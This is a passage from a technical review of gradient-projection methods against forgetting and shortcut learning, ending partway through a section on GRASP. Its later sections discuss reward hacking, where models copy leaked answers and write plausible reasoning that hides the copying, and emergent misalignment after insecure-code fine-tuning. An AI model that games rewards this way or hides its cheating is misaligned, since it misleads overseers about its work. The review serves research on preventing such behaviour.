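GPM was the only continual-learning method in the table that improved when the network trained on each task's data five times instead of once. The others forgot roughly twice as much. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, GPM reached 72.5% accuracy with almost no forgetting. Replay reached 71.7% but lost 6 points on old tasks.

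These are older results from small image classifiers, and some of the tests gave the networks help. For CIFAR-100, the network had a separate output layer for each task, and the researchers told it which one to use. When Saha and colleagues taught a network one digit at a time without that hint, GPM lost 26 points on old digits and ended at 70.7%, while the best replay method reached 81.8%. This test is closer to safety fine-tuning, because a chatbot has to work out without being told whether a request calls for a refusal.

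### Selective projection in 2026

More recent work tries to make OGD more efficient by projecting less often. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, called SFAO. For each layer, SFAO computes the cosine similarity between the new gradient and each gradient in a random sample of stored ones, and takes the highest value. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the highest value is above an upper threshold, SFAO accepts the gradient unchanged. If it is below a lower threshold, SFAO discards the update. If it is between the two thresholds, SFAO projects the gradient.

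SFAO's rule can accept a step that harms an old task, although Singh and colleagues argue that accepted steps are safe for old tasks. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the new gradient is (1, 0). The highest similarity is 1, so SFAO accepts the step. But the similarity to the second stored gradient is −0.6, so the step raises that task's loss. GEM would have detected the conflict because it checks every old task.

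SFAO used far less memory than OGD on the MNIST benchmarks, but slightly more on Split CIFAR-100. On Split MNIST, where each task introduces different digits, it used 154 megabytes compared with OGD's 1,442. On five Permuted MNIST tasks, it used 155 megabytes compared with 7,278.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On four benchmarks, SFAO's best setting was 0.5 to 2.8 points less accurate than OGD. SFAO was more accurate on two others. It averaged 26.3% over the ten tasks of TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, compared with 20.9% for OGD. On Split MNIST, it averaged 80.5%, compared with 68.0% for OGD.

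On Split MNIST, OGD did worse than ordinary training, which has no protection against forgetting and averaged 75.7%. OGD kept 99.9% accuracy on the first task but reached only 42.7% on the last, which suggests that the constraint left too little room to learn. Synaptic intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights instead of projecting gradients, averaged 97.0%.

### What the guarantees leave open

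The methods guarantee different things about old tasks. With GEM, a small step does not raise the average loss on the saved examples of any old task, although individual answers may get worse. A-GEM guarantees only that the average loss over a sample from all the old tasks does not rise. OGD keeps particular output scores fixed to first order. GPM keeps each layer's response exactly the same, but only for inputs that lie entirely within the stored directions. In safety fine-tuning, each guarantee would be a reason to expect a model to keep abilities that the reference data represent well.

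The guarantees don't cover how the network solves the new task. Suppose the linear layer has a third input. The first input matters for an old ability, the second measures how harmful a request's purpose is, and the third measures how alarming its words are. A harmful training example might be (0.6, 0.8, 1.6). After projection removes the first direction, the gradient is proportional to (0, 0.8, 1.6). Each step therefore preserves the old ability but changes the weight on alarming words twice as much as the weight on purpose, so the layer mostly learns the shortcut.

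Lopez-Paz and Ranzato interpret GEM as learning the correlations that several tasks share, and they connect this with the idea that causal relationships stay the same across environments. On this interpretation, learning a shortcut that works in only one task would raise the loss on another, and GEM would remove the conflicting part of the update. In safety fine-tuning, the saved examples could include "How do I kill a frozen program?" with a helpful answer. An update that taught the model to refuse any request containing the word "kill" would conflict with this example.

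Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did not test this interpretation. It also depends on having saved examples that contradict the shortcut, and trainers who have such examples could add them to the training data instead. The benchmarks in this section could not show whether the interpretation is correct, because each task's test pictures resemble its training pictures. A network could therefore have scored well with a shortcut, as one did with the stars and moons.

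## What projection costs in the ability to learn

Removing part of a gradient by projection also removes some of the progress the step would have made. The amount depends on how much of the gradient lies in the blocked directions, and trainers can calculate it before taking the step.

### How much progress a step loses

Let u be a blocked direction of length one, and let c be the cosine similarity between u and the gradient g. If |g| is the length of the gradient, its component along u has length c|g|. That component is at right angles to the projected gradient g̃, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

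|g̃|² = |g|² − c²|g|² = (1 − c²)|g|²

To first order, an ordinary step lowers the loss by η|g|² and a projected step lowers it by η|g̃|², which is 1 − c² times as much.

| Cosine c | Progress left | Projected steps needed to match one ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

In the first two-weight example, the gradient (1, 3) had a cosine of about 0.95 with the blocked axis, so projection left only a tenth of the progress.

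When several blocked directions are at right angles to one another, their values of c² add up. Ten directions that each have a cosine of only 0.3 with the gradient remove 90% of the progress. Ten random directions in a model with a billion parameters would remove about a hundred-millionth of it, so the number of directions matters much less than where they point. If training is instead confined to an allowed subspace, it keeps only c² of its progress, where c is the cosine between the gradient and that subspace.

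The linear layer from the previous section shows how projection affects a whole training run. Its old input was (1, 0) and its new input was (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. The output for the new input had to rise by 1, and the first projected step raised it by 0.64. Each further step closes 64% of the remaining gap, so less than 5% of the original gap is left after three steps. With a new input of about (0.9, 0.44), each step would close only 19% of the remaining gap, and it would take 11 steps to close 90% of the original gap.

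Projected training also has to change the weights more to get the same increase in the new output. Ordinary training can raise that output by 1 with a weight change of length 1. Projected training needs a change of length 1.25 when the cosine is 0.6 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. A longer change can do more damage to the layer's responses to inputs that the stored directions don't cover.

### Why overlapping inputs are the hard case

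If the cosine is 1, the layer learns nothing. In *TRGP*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe a new task with the same labels as the old one but with the sign of every input reversed. The two sets of inputs span the same subspace, so projection removes the entire gradient. In a contrasting example, the new inputs are at right angles to the old ones, and projection removes none of it. They conjecture that projection hinders learning most when the new task is closely related to old ones, especially if it requires opposite responses.

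No linear layer could solve both tasks in the reversed example anyway, because reversing its input reverses its output. But GPM, which stores the main directions of each layer's inputs, preserves the old responses in every layer of a deep network. This is stricter than the old task requires, because different responses in the middle layers could lead to the same final answer.

Related tasks often have overlapping inputs, and Hess and colleagues note that orthogonal projection struggles or breaks down when the overlap is large. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) measured a related problem on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers. Inputs from old tasks barely activated some directions, and inputs from the new task activated them similarly weakly, so these directions were free but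 of little use for learning the new task.

### How the free directions run out

GPM adds directions after every task and never removes any. Saha and colleagues list how many it stored in each layer during one run of ten Permuted MNIST tasks.

| Layer | Inputs to the layer | Stored after task 1 | After task 3 | After task 6 | After task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 784 | 81 | 222 | 390 | 543 |
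| Second | 100 | 60 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 100 | 41 | 71 | 84 | 88 |

After the sixth task, the second layer had no free directions left, so its weights could not change during the last four tasks. The network could still learn because the other two layers had some free directions, but the first layer was running out of them too. Before the tenth task, it had stored 512 of its 784 directions, so a random input direction would have had, on average, about 35% of its squared length in the free subspace.

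Unrelated tasks use up the gradient space faster. When Saha and colleagues trained a network on five different image datasets, GPM had constrained 78% of the space by the end. They warn that once GPM reaches capacity, "no new learning will be possible". Projection therefore has difficulty both with related tasks, because they need directions that are already blocked, and with unrelated tasks, because they use up the free directions.

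A good way to measure how much projection impairs learning is to test each new task immediately after the network learns it, before forgetting can affect the result. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports this measure for several methods. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, new-task accuracy averaged 71.5% with GPM and 77.5% with A-GEM, which projects only when a step would raise the average loss on old tasks. On twenty tasks from MiniImageNet, another set of photographs, the averages were 61.6% and 67.6%. On Permuted MNIST the gap was less than one percentage point, even though one layer had filled up.

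GPM still had the higher average accuracy at the end of training, by 8.5 points on CIFAR-100, because A-GEM forgot more. In this test, GPM's advantage in retaining old tasks therefore outweighed its six-point loss on new ones, but the balance would be different for trainers who cared mainly about the new behaviour.

Language models can face the same limit when they learn a sequence of tasks with LoRA. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) describes O-LoRA, which gives each task its own matrices A and B, as based on the rule that the rows of each new A must be at right angles to the rows of every earlier A. Under this rule, a layer with 4,096 inputs can fit at most 512 tasks of rank 8. In practice, O-LoRA only penalizes overlap in the loss, so the directions can start to overlap before the layer reaches that limit.

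*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) reports such an overlap in a model that learned facts in monthly batches. The squared overlap between new and earlier directions rose from 0.002 in the second month to 0.048 in the twenty-third, which the paper describes as consistent with growing pressure on the subspace. But the overlap rose by about 0.002 per month. If the measure adds up the overlap with all earlier months, it would rise at this rate even if the overlap with each month stayed constant. The protection was also not very effective, as average retention of the facts was 0.644 with O-LoRA and 0.657 with plain LoRA.

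### Lost improvements on old tasks

Learning a new task can also improve a network's performance on an old task, but methods that always project, such as OGD and GPM, prevent most of this improvement.

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, derived two conditions under which an ordinary step does at least as well as a projected one. First, a large enough share of the new task's gradient must lie in the subspace of the old task's inputs. For very small steps, the cosine between the gradient and that subspace must be at least about 0.71, which means projection would remove at least half of the progress on the new task. Second, the new gradient must point in a similar enough direction to the old task's gradient. If both conditions hold and the learning rate is low enough, one ordinary step leaves the combined loss on the two tasks no higher than a projected step would. If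 the two gradients stay aligned throughout training, the old task's loss also ends no higher than it began.

Their method, CUBER, checks these conditions separately for each layer and each old task. If the new gradient has little overlap with the old subspace, CUBER projects, which does little to hinder learning the new task. If the overlap is large but the gradients don't agree, it also projects, but lets the new task reuse the old weights, as TRGP does. If the overlap is large and the gradients agree, it stops projecting and adds a penalty for changing the weights within the old subspace.

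The paper reports positive backward transfer on several benchmarks. In exchange, CUBER gives up the guarantee that old responses stay the same. It also uses gradients computed before training on the new task to determine whether tasks agree, and these gradients may become inaccurate as training proceeds.

### Reusing or releasing blocked directions

TRGP (trust region gradient projection) keeps the old weights fixed but lets each new task rescale their effect. For each layer, it selects the old tasks, usually two, whose input subspaces contain the largest parts of the new task's gradient. It then learns a small matrix that rescales and mixes the layer's frozen responses along those tasks' directions.

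In the linear layer, this matrix would be a single number s that multiplies the frozen first weight, which is 2. The new task's output starts at 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Setting s = 1.83 raises it to about 3 without changing the weights. The old task keeps s = 1, so its output is still 2.

Yang and colleagues instead released some of the blocked directions. Their method, ROGO, searches the frozen subspace for directions close to the main gradients of the new task. It lets training change the network's response along these directions, penalizes large changes, and then merges the result into the shared weights. The table compares the three methods' final average accuracy in percent.

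| Benchmark | GPM | TRGP | ROGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 93.9 | 96.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| MiniImageNet | 60.4 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Five image datasets | 91.2 | 93.6 | Not tested |

TRGP protects old tasks at least about as well as GPM does, but it no longer produces a single model, because the network has to store separate matrices for each task and select the right ones. Yang and colleagues found that after 20 MiniImageNet tasks, these matrices had around 50 times as many parameters as the original network. When they merged TRGP's changes into one set of weights, with a penalty like ROGO's, its accuracy on Permuted MNIST fell to about 77%. A chatbot using TRGP would have to identify a request as harmful before it could select the matrices for handling harmful requests.

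ROGO keeps a single network but gives up some protection of old tasks. On CIFAR-100, its new-task accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 71.5% for GPM. With a strict threshold for releasing directions, accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 1.3 points. With the loosest threshold, which released 81% of the frozen subspace in one layer, it fell by 3.0 points, and final accuracy dropped to 72.0%, slightly below GPM's. ROGO also takes about 50% longer to train than GPM.

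*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) allows updates along every old direction, with smaller updates along directions that mattered more for earlier tasks. Old responses can therefore change even along directions that GPM would have protected completely.

### Projecting less often or less strongly

Another option is to project only when tasks conflict, as GEM and A-GEM do. This protects only the old loss, not the old responses.

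Even this looser rule can seriously impair learning. Hess and colleagues trained networks on both new examples and saved old ones, with and without GEM's projection. The projection raised final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7% on digits rotated by different angles, but lowered it from 48.6% to 23.9% on one CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 22.8% to 7.1% on another. A-GEM's projection made almost no difference, and in one experiment it changed no gradients.

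SFAO, a method from Singh and colleagues, accepts, projects or discards each update. On Split MNIST, it reached 86.8% accuracy on the last task, about twice that of OGD, but was about six points less accurate than OGD on the first. On Split CIFAR-100, OGD did better on the last task, where a small network reached 66.0% with OGD and 23.6% with SFAO.

Trainers can also remove only a share ω of the blocked component, which leaves 1 − ωc² of the progress. With a cosine of 0.9, removing half of the component leaves about 60% of the progress, compared with 19% for full removal, but it also leaves half of the unwanted movement.

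*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes DiGraP, a method that learns this share during training. DiGraP is meant to keep a fine-tuned model accurate on unfamiliar data by limiting how far it moves from its original weights. If the next step would take a layer further from its original weights, DiGraP removes a share ω of the gradient's component along the direction from the original weights to the current ones.

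Each layer has its own projection strength ω, between 0 and 1. It starts at 0 because full projection early in training can keep the model from fitting the new data. Training then lowers ω if the component removed in the previous step would still reduce the loss, and raises ω if that component would increase the loss.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy on these unfamiliar pictures was 34.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 36.2% with a simple penalty on distance from the original weights, and 38.0% with DiGraP. Accuracy on photographs stayed at about 82%. Learning ω helped only a little in a related test, where DiGraP averaged 61.2% on unfamiliar pictures with ω learned and 60.8% with ω fixed at 0.9.

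Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images. One test, VQA-CE, consists of questions on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. DiGraP raised accuracy on it from 71.7% to 73.6%, but accuracy on ordinary questions also rose, from 86.3% to 87.4%. More than half of the gain on VQA-CE could therefore reflect general improvement. FTP, a method that places stricter limits on how far the weights can move, reached only 64.1% on VQA-CE and 81.8% on ordinary questions. But it did better than DiGraP on the three least familiar datasets, averaging 42.0% compared with 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that DiGraP's weaker constraint may explain this difference.

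### When a shortcut and the intended mechanism share features

The same calculation applies when researchers block a shortcut. Suppose the intended mechanism depends on the purpose of a request, and the update that would teach it has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for alarming words. Blocking that direction leaves 64% of the progress on the intended mechanism. If the cosine is 0.9, only 19% remains.

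The two parameter updates probably overlap somewhat, because harmful requests often contain alarming words. Experiments in which Zhang and colleagues replaced words also suggested that the model's reaction to such words contributes to justified refusals. But they measured activations, which don't reveal the cosine between the updates.

Projection leaves the shared features in place, so the model can still use what it already learned about them. But this causes a problem when safety training needs to change how the model responds to those features. For instance, the original model might respond in much the same way to "kill" in a question about a person and in one about a frozen program. The model would then have to learn the difference through other features, such as the surrounding words.

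Blocking a direction can also give a different shortcut an advantage. Suppose a model could learn to refuse long requests, and the update for this has a cosine of 0.1 with the blocked direction. After projection, that update keeps 99% of its progress in lowering the loss, while an intended update with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 19%. If both lowered the loss equally before projection, the update for refusing long requests now lowers it about five times as much per step.

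Remedies for lost plasticity could also let the model learn the shortcut that projection is meant to block. ROGO releases the blocked directions that are closest to the new task's gradients, and DiGraP weakens projection when the removed component would have lowered the loss. These rules help a network learn new tasks in continual learning, but in safety fine-tuning they could also restore the shortcut, because training favors a shortcut when it lowers the loss. Projecting only when gradients conflict avoids this problem if the reference data contradict the shortcut.

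Trainers could estimate in advance how much useful learning projection would remove by measuring c on different kinds of examples. A high c on ordinary safety data is ambiguous, because it could come from the shortcut or from what the shortcut shares with the intended mechanism. Harmful requests in mild language would be more informative, because a model cannot learn to refuse them by reacting to alarming words. If their gradients also have a large component in the blocked subspace, projection would remove learning that the trainers want.

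## The view that projection can block shortcuts

The case for using projection against shortcuts rests mainly on two experiments from 2026, neither of which involves safety fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues trained models to answer questions about short videos and blocked a shortcut that let the models answer without the video. Deng and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems that gave away the answer, and confined its updates to directions learned from clean data. Both groups could measure a model's reliance on the shortcut, Shin's by removing the video and Deng's by removing the leaked answer.

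The reasoning is the same in both cases. Several mechanisms can lower the same loss, and training strengthens whichever lowers it fastest. If projection removes the directions that a shortcut depends on, training has to lower the loss through another mechanism, which may be the intended one.

### A video model that can answer without the video

Shin and colleagues built their questions from Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of simple actions with everyday objects. Each question asks which of three or four descriptions fits the clip. Most of the wrong descriptions mention the same objects as the correct one and differ only in what happens over time, such as pushing something from left to right instead of right to left. A model should therefore need the clip to answer correctly.

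The researchers also tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the text alone. They gave each question three times, without the clip, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts text and video, and dropped the roughly 10% that it answered correctly every time. On the remaining test questions, the model scored 19.3% without the clip. This is below the 25.7% expected from guessing, but the filter had removed questions that this model tended to guess correctly.

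Ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on about 57,000 questions raised accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6%. But accuracy without the clip also rose, from 19.3% to 49.8%. Shin and colleagues call this rise the text-only gain, here 30.5 percentage points. The model had learned some regularity in the wording that predicted the answer. They did not identify the regularity, but the text-only gain appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), with as few as 1,000 training questions, and in all seven models they tested.

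With the video, accuracy on questions from the same dataset is so high that the shortcut looks harmless. It looks worse on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and differently worded questions, where fine-tuning left accuracy with the video unchanged at 61.1% but raised accuracy without it from 21.3% to 38.3%.

### How VETO blocks the text directions

Shin and colleagues call their method VETO, short for Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection. It has four steps:

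1. Set aside 400 training questions and run the original model on them without the clips. The correct answers are not needed.
2. For each layer that LoRA will change, collect the layer's inputs at every token.
3. Find the main directions of these inputs, as GPM does for an old task, and keep the smallest number that hold 95% of the energy.
4. Fine-tune as usual, but after every step multiply LoRA's matrix A by P = I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the stored directions.

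In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the third step kept an average of 250 directions per layer, about 7% of the available dimensions. These directions also held almost 95% of the energy in 1,000 other questions, so 400 questions were enough to find them.

As with GPM, fine-tuning does not change the layer's response to any input in the blocked subspace. GPM uses this property to preserve an old task, whereas VETO uses it to stop the model from learning new ways to answer from the text. The fine-tuned model can still infer from the text anything the original model could.

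The model can still learn from the clip because the clip changes the inputs. A layer's input can be written as t + v, where t lies in the blocked subspace and v is at right angles to it. Multiplying by P removes t and leaves v, so the update contributes ΔWP(t + v) = ΔWv, and fine-tuning can change only the response to v. At the text tokens, v holds 5% of the energy without a clip and about 12% with one. The increase is largest in the part of the attention layers that carries information the text tokens have received from the video.

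### Why the projection follows the optimiser step

The earlier examples used plain gradient steps, but most developers train large models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers average recent gradients and divide each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This rescaling can undo a projection.

In the two-weight example, removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the gradient (1, 3) left (−1, 1). If Adam then halves the second entry, the result is (−1, 0.5). Its inner product with (1, 1) is −0.5, so the update moves along the blocked direction again. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves an upper bound on the size of this movement that depends on how unevenly Adam scales the weights.

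VETO avoids the problem by projecting the LoRA matrix itself after Adam has changed it. Shin and colleagues measured at every epoch how much of the matrix lay in the blocked subspace, and the amount stayed at zero in every run.

### Results with VETO

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on test questions from the training dataset.

| Training | Accuracy with the clip (%) | Text-only gain (points) |
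|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | +30.5 |
| VETO | 89.2 | +6.0 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 89.6 | +30.4 |
| Options reshuffled every epoch | 89.4 | +30.2 |
| LMH | 83.4 | +13.3 |
| mDPO | 87.0 | +26.1 |
| Projection at the start only | 88.7 | +30.0 |
| Projection after training only | 82.4 | +2.4 |

VETO removed about 80% of the text-only gain and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The remaining gain of 6.0 points may not come from a shortcut. The original model scored below chance because of the filter, so random guessing would show a gain of 6.4 points. With VETO, accuracy without the clip was 25.3%, almost exactly chance.

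Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect, which shows that the directions from the text-only inputs matter and that VETO doesn't work simply by restricting the update.

Two other methods change the loss instead of the update. LMH first trains a model on the text alone and then weakens the training signal on questions that this model can answer. mDPO is a preference method that penalises an answer if it stays just as likely when most of the video is blacked out. Both were less accurate than VETO and left more of the shortcut in place. LMH took about five times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and mDPO about three times as long, while VETO took 6% longer. But Shin and colleagues ran LMH and mDPO only once each, and the other methods three times.

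The timing of the projection mattered. When the researchers projected only at the start, the update drifted back into the blocked subspace and the shortcut formed almost as strongly as before. Projecting only after training removed nearly all of the shortcut but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, evidently because ordinary training had also used the blocked directions for part of the real task. With projection at every step, the model learned that part through other directions. This is good evidence for the central claim, because the constraint changed how the model learned the task with almost no loss of accuracy.

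Blocking more directions helped further. The text-only gain was 12.9 points with a threshold of 90% instead of 95%, and 1.1 points with a threshold of 99%, which blocked about a quarter of all dimensions. Accuracy at the 99% threshold was 89.5%, so the model could evidently still learn the task outside the blocked directions.

### Results on unfamiliar videos

If the text shortcut had displaced useful learning, a model trained without it should do better on other benchmarks. Shin and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks they had not used in training, after applying the same filter to each.

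| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | VETO | Text-only gain, ordinary | Text-only gain, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | +17.0 | +4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 | +13.5 | +7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | +10.9 | +5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | +7.8 | +3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | +7.6 | +3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 | +4.0 | +2.4 |

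VETO was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all six benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. On MVBench, it only prevented a loss of accuracy. Blocking random directions again made little difference, giving 62.1% on Perception Test, compared with 64.3% for VETO.

The text-only gain shrank less on the other benchmarks than on the training dataset. One reason may be that the blocked directions came from questions about Something-Something v2. These directions captured only about four fifths of the energy in the other benchmarks' text, so more of that text could still affect the update.

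The shortcut in the main experiment came from descriptions that followed fixed templates, which might have made it unusually easy to block, so Shin and colleagues also trained on two datasets with freely worded questions. VETO reduced the text-only gain from 8.1 to 1.3 points on NExT-QA and from 11.6 to 1.3 on STAR, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether the model now uses the video

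A low score without the clip shows that a model cannot answer from the text, but not how it answers with the clip. Shin and colleagues ran two further tests.

They first measured how undecided the model was, using the entropy of its probabilities for the options as a percentage of the maximum, which occurs when all options are equally likely. After ordinary fine-tuning, the entropy was 16% without the clip and 2% with it, so the model had nearly settled on an answer even without the clip. With VETO, the entropy was 68% without the clip and 2% with it.

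They then left the clip in the input but stopped the text tokens from reading the video tokens. The ordinarily fine-tuned model still correctly answered 51% of the questions it had previously got right. The model trained with VETO correctly answered 30%, about the same as the original model.

These tests show that the answers now depend on the clip. The model could still have learned a visual shortcut, such as a cue in a single frame that happens to accompany an action in this dataset. VETO would not block that, because it restricts only responses to the text. The gains on other benchmarks make it unlikely that the model relies entirely on such cues. Shin and colleagues warn against assuming that a model trained with VETO is faithful to the video beyond what they measured.

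Within the chosen directions, VETO also blocks legitimate learning from the text, such as the meaning of an unfamiliar term in a question. This did little harm because the original model could already read the questions and mainly had to learn about the videos. The researchers could also isolate the shortcut easily by deleting the video. A safety shortcut may be harder to isolate, because a request's purpose and its alarming words are in the same text.

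### Confining training to trusted directions

Deng and colleagues used a task from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). It consists of mathematics problems that each begin with the correct answer, disguised as an identification number. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so copying the number earns the same reward as solving the problem. Wang and colleagues found that models trained this way often wrote plausible reasoning that hid the copying, but failed when the number was missing or wrong.

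Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 24,379 of these problems. The proxy reward is the model's score when the problems include the leaked answers, and the true reward is its score when they don't.

Their method builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that the single largest direction of change in each weight matrix can reproduce nearly all the reasoning improvement from reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues compared this direction after 20 and 80 training steps. The average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.8 in a run without the leaked answers and about 0.2 lower in a run that exploited them, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

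The researchers interpret this as the update drifting away from honest learning. But the comparison does not show that the drift caused the cheating, because any model that learned one skill and then another might show a similar change of direction.

To prevent the drift, they confine each weight matrix to the main output directions of a short supervised run on clean examples, a method they call trusted-direction gradient alignment, or TDGA. The top K directions form the columns of U, and during reinforcement learning TDGA replaces the matrix's gradient G with

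G̃ = UΛUᵀG

Λ is a table with the weights α₁ to α_K on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each weight is that direction's share of the total strength of the K directions:

αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

where σᵢ is the singular value, which measures how strongly clean training changed the layer along direction i.

Suppose K is 2 and the singular values are 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the gradient has a component of 2 along each direction, TDGA keeps 1.5 of the first and 0.5 of the second, and discards everything outside the two directions. Plain confinement would keep both components at 2.

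VETO multiplies the update on the right, which limits the inputs a layer can learn to respond to, while TDGA multiplies the gradient on the left, which limits how the layer's output can change. Under TDGA with K = 1, a layer can still learn to respond to any input, including the leaked answer, but the learned response can change the layer's output only along a single line. TDGA therefore relies on the trusted output directions being useful for solving problems and not for copying answers.

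### Results with TDGA

With ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps as the model learned to copy. The next table gives the true reward and includes two methods that do not restrict the direction of the update. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes the first, gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients. The second, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), favours solutions that are barely affected by small changes in the weights.

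| Method | After one epoch | After two epochs | Highest at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

After two epochs, models trained without TDGA could no longer solve any of the problems without the leaked answer, while those trained with TDGA solved slightly more than half.

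Choosing the rank K involves a trade-off, because more directions give the model more ways to learn both the task and the shortcut. With rank 1, the proxy reward had not reached 0.9 after 400 steps. With ranks 5 and 10, the model resisted the loophole only until about step 200, but its true reward peaked slightly higher.

The scores after two epochs may make the higher ranks look safer than they are. Each step used 2,048 items. If these were generated answers, with eight per problem, two epochs took about 190 steps. The scores would then have been measured just before the models with ranks 5 and 10 began to exploit the loophole.

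### What might explain the delay

TDGA delays cheating in this task, but the results do not show that the trusted directions are the reason. Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one task.

They report no test with random directions, which was the most informative control for VETO. That test would matter here because reinforcement learning can work in a very small space. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion, and the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If so few parameters are enough, a random subspace might also preserve the model's ability and delay the cheating, so good performance within a small subspace does not prove that its directions are special.

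TDGA may also just slow learning. Its weights add up to 1, so at rank 10 they average 0.1. If the weights were equal and the optimiser took plain gradient steps, TDGA would be the same as plain confinement with a tenth of the learning rate. Adam would largely cancel this reduction, because it divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, but Deng and colleagues do not name their optimiser.

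The weights cannot fully explain the results. The rank-1 version avoided the shortcut longest, even though its only weight is 1, which does not shrink the gradient. But keeping a single output direction discards most of a typical gradient, which could also slow learning.

Slower learning could produce much of the pattern in the table. Ordinary training reached a true reward of 0.505 before it collapsed, so a much slower version of the same run would spend many steps near that level. TDGA's highest scores were only 0.017 to 0.036 above that, and SAM's peak was about as high. With 1,498 test problems, two equally good models could easily differ by 0.02 by chance. The table also does not include a score from before training, so it does not show how much mathematics the model learned under TDGA.

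A fair test would compare TDGA with ordinary training at a lower learning rate, once both have reached the same proxy reward. If TDGA still had a higher true reward, slower learning would not explain the difference. Ordinary training should also get the same clean examples, since TDGA might benefit from them regardless of how it uses them.

Delaying a shortcut does not necessarily prevent it. Wang and colleagues made their loophole harder to exploit by replacing the leaked answer with a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to exploit the loophole when the calculation had more steps, but the reward ended close to 1 in every version.

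*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) provides some independent support for TDGA's premise that the main directions of an update carry the task. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three language models on classification tasks with known shortcuts. In one task, models had to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of certain social groups often accompanied the toxic label. After training, the researchers kept only the largest 5% to 20% of the directions in each weight matrix's total change. This reduced the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and those that did not by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

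Sun and Troitskii also ran the kind of controls that TDGA lacks. Keeping the smallest directions or random ones worked less well. Training with LoRA at a limited rank hardly reduced the gap, although it also produced a low-rank update. They suggest that the model learns both the task and the shortcut in whatever directions are available. If the same is true in reinforcement learning, limiting the number of directions would not be enough to explain TDGA's results, and the choice of directions would matter. But they removed directions after training and tested only classification, so the argument is indirect.

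### Blocking emergent misalignment

Another experiment is more closely related to safety, although it does not train a model to be safer. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a shortcut in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The training examples all look like the work of someone hiding malicious intent, so the model learns that persona along with the coding task.

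Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice. After an ordinary LoRA run, it finds the largest direction of change in each layer. This consists of an input pattern v and an output direction u, both of length one. GRASP then discards the trained weights, starts again from the original model and subtracts this one component from every gradient:

G̃ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

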